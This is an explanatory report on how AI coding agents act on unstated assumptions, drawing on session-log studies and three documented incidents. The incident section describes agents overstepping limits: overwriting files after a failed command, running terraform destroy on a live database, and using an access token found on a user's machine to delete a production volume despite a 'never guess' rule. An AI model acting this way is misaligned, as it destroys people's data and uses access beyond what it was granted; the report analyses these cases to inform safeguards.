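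Uneven reporting could reverse the order of the categories. Suppose developers notice and complain about 80% of broken rules but only 10% of wrong assumptions. A log with 80 complaints about rules and 25 about assumptions would then come from 100 broken rules and 250 wrong assumptions. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the mistakes themselves may rank differently from the complaints in the table. For the same reason, the 12% can't be compared with laboratory results such as DevIntent's violation rates.

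### Pushback and surviving code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, larger version of that collection, with almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts as of September 2026. In sessions with Claude Code, developers pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Together, these affected 50.2% of prompts.

That is far more friction than Tang and colleagues found. Their terminal sessions had only about five episodes per 100 developer messages. The two studies share some of their data, so much of the difference probably comes from how they count. Baumann and colleagues classify each message separately and count reports that something failed as pushback. If a developer writes "it still doesn't work" three times, they count three pushbacks, while Tang and colleagues might record one episode or, if the evidence is thin, none.

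Frequent pushback is also compatible with good results. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more on a 100-point success scale, and human ratings of a sample were similar. Much of the pushback may therefore be routine requests for changes after the developer sees a first version. Some of these requests may come from requirements the developer had only just thought of.

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Developers dropped 29.8% before committing, and someone had overwritten most of the rest. Developers may have dropped code because it relied on a wrong assumption, but they may also have been trying out an idea or have found a simpler solution.

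The survival of an agent's code is equally weak evidence that it does what the developer wanted. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. In these sessions, 65.0% of the agent's code survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that developers scrutinized it less.

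Their security scan partly supports the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in collaborative sessions and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may also have differed, and an automatic scanner finds only the kinds of flaw it has rules for. Still, some of the surviving code contained problems that the developer had either missed or accepted.

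Both studies rely on developers who chose to publish their sessions, mostly early adopters working on public projects. About 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code. A bank's internal team might write more detailed requests or have more unwritten rules for an agent to break.

### How often agents stop to ask

In the SWE-chat sessions, Claude Code asked the developer for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns. It is unclear whether that is too low, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and many requests, such as running the tests again, need no clarification. To find out, someone would have to identify the turns in which the agent faced an open choice that mattered.

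Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, gives a more favourable picture. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is consistent with a model that can partly tell when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before making changes, may affect the result.

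Another sample covered 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something technical it didn't know | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
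| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could manage the rest alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Almost half of the agent's stops were to offer a choice or clarify a request, both of which can prevent an unstated assumption. About a third of user interruptions happened because the user had information that the agent lacked or had got wrong. The data doesn't show how many of these interruptions the agent could have avoided by asking or by reading a file.

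In SWE-chat, unlike in Anthropic's data, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask them questions. Baumann and colleagues call it surprising how rarely the agent stopped, but don't explain it. Anthropic's sample comes from all interactive use, while SWE-chat's comes from developers who publish their logs. The two datasets also cover different periods, and each team used its own classifier to decide what counted as a question. Outsiders can't easily find out which of these differences matters most, because they can inspect the SWE-chat sessions but not Anthropic's.

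Neither source is directly comparable with the simulated clients in SWE-Clar, because real users may answer slowly, vaguely or not at all.

### What reaches the prompt

Session logs don't show how developers arrive at their first message. To find out, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang interviewed 18 practitioners from 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025 for *From Requirements to Code* (2025). Most worked from user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user wants to do, and a few also had formal specifications.

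They rarely gave these documents to a model unchanged. One developer in the health sector had asked for a command interface for a measuring instrument directly from a list of requirements, and had never got usable code that way. A software architect at a smart-city company found that implementing a whole requirement at once produced results that needed too much adapting to be worthwhile.

The practitioners first broke the requirement into small programming tasks, then added design decisions and constraints from the existing system. A team lead described working out the program's structure on their own, including which functions to call and how to connect to the database, before turning to ChatGPT. The paper describes this practice as unanimous, but lists 12 of the 18 practitioners as having confirmed it.

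For a login system, the requirement might be that customers can sign in with an email address and password. A developer could turn this into the task of writing a function that compares the password with a bcrypt hash and returns a token that expires after an hour. The developer has then settled two of the open choices in Wu's login example, which an agent starting from the original requirement has to settle itself.

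The architect added that developers have always broken requirements down like this, and that the process is hard to describe because it "happens subconsciously". A developer who can't easily say which decisions they normally make while planning will have trouble telling an agent how to make them, or noticing which ones are missing from a prompt.

Ullrich and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, and many of the interviewees worked at companies that were still evaluating these tools. The interviews took place before most developers had agents that could read a whole project, and all the participants used chat programs or assistants built into an editor. The study is good evidence that written requirements leave out details that developers need, but weak evidence of how many teams still supply those details by hand.

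More recent data suggests agents now make many of the detailed decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

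This division of labour seems sensible except when an execution decision affects the customer, as keeping login sessions in memory does. The classifier also counts only the decisions it detects in the transcript, so it could easily miss the choice of where to store sessions if neither the user nor the agent mentioned it. The models that list assumptions sometimes missed that choice too.

The same study found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject well. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices that it mishandles a month-end case. Such a user leaves the model fewer gaps to fill and is better able to catch a wrong guess.

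The comparison is partly circular, because the classifier used the precision of a person's instructions as a sign of expertise. It controls for task type and value, among other things, so easier tasks alone probably don't explain the difference. But the study didn't test whether novices would do as well if they wrote more precise instructions.

### Three accidents

People usually notice when an agent deletes something because of a wrong assumption about its environment. Three such cases are documented well enough to follow step by step.

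In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly said that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed. Listing the directory's contents would have shown that the folder was missing.

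The agent then moved the files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, this overwrote all but one, and attempts to undo the damage failed. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before it. That would explain why only one was left.

In the second case, the developer shared the agent's mistaken belief. Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), who runs an online course platform, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started creating duplicates.

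Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would remove the remaining resources with `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue.

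Neither of them checked which resources the state file now listed. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one table had 1.9 million rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

The agent had announced the command, so Grigorev had a chance to object, but the assumption that it would affect only the duplicates was unstated. Grigorev blames himself, partly for relying on the agent to run such commands. Claude had earlier advised him to keep the new site separate from the existing infrastructure, but he overruled it to save a few dollars a month.

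Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code can be set to ask permission before certain actions, but some developers prefer to let it work without asking. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were watching for trouble. Grigorev was also watching, but the agent's explanation matched what he already believed.

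The third accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it met an obstacle and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent as later saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

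The volume belonged to the live system. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's write-up for Railway, adds that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control over the whole account. It used the token to send a delete command directly to Railway's API. Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API carried it out immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone, although Railway later recovered all the data.

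The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the record of its actions, because it came only after Crane asked why the agent had deleted the volume. The explanation also opens with "never guess". This is apparently a rule from the agent's instructions, and if so, the agent guessed despite being explicitly told not to.

Cases like these can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody reports the occasions when an agent's unchecked guess was right. They also over-represent sudden, dramatic losses. Tang and colleagues labelled only 11 of their 16,118 episodes as damage that was hard to reverse, and Anthropic's classifier classified 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API as irreversible. All three cases involve beliefs about the environment, probably because a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a wrongly sorted list.

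A single case also cannot isolate the cause. Grigorev's accident required a missing state file, infrastructure shared between two projects, the wrong command and a person who let it run. A tired engineer working without AI could have made the same mistake, and there is no matching set of such cases to compare it with.

Case reports are more useful for finding a step where someone could have prevented the damage. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. Railway now also applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, so customers have time to recover the data even if neither the agent nor the developer noticed the assumption beforehand.
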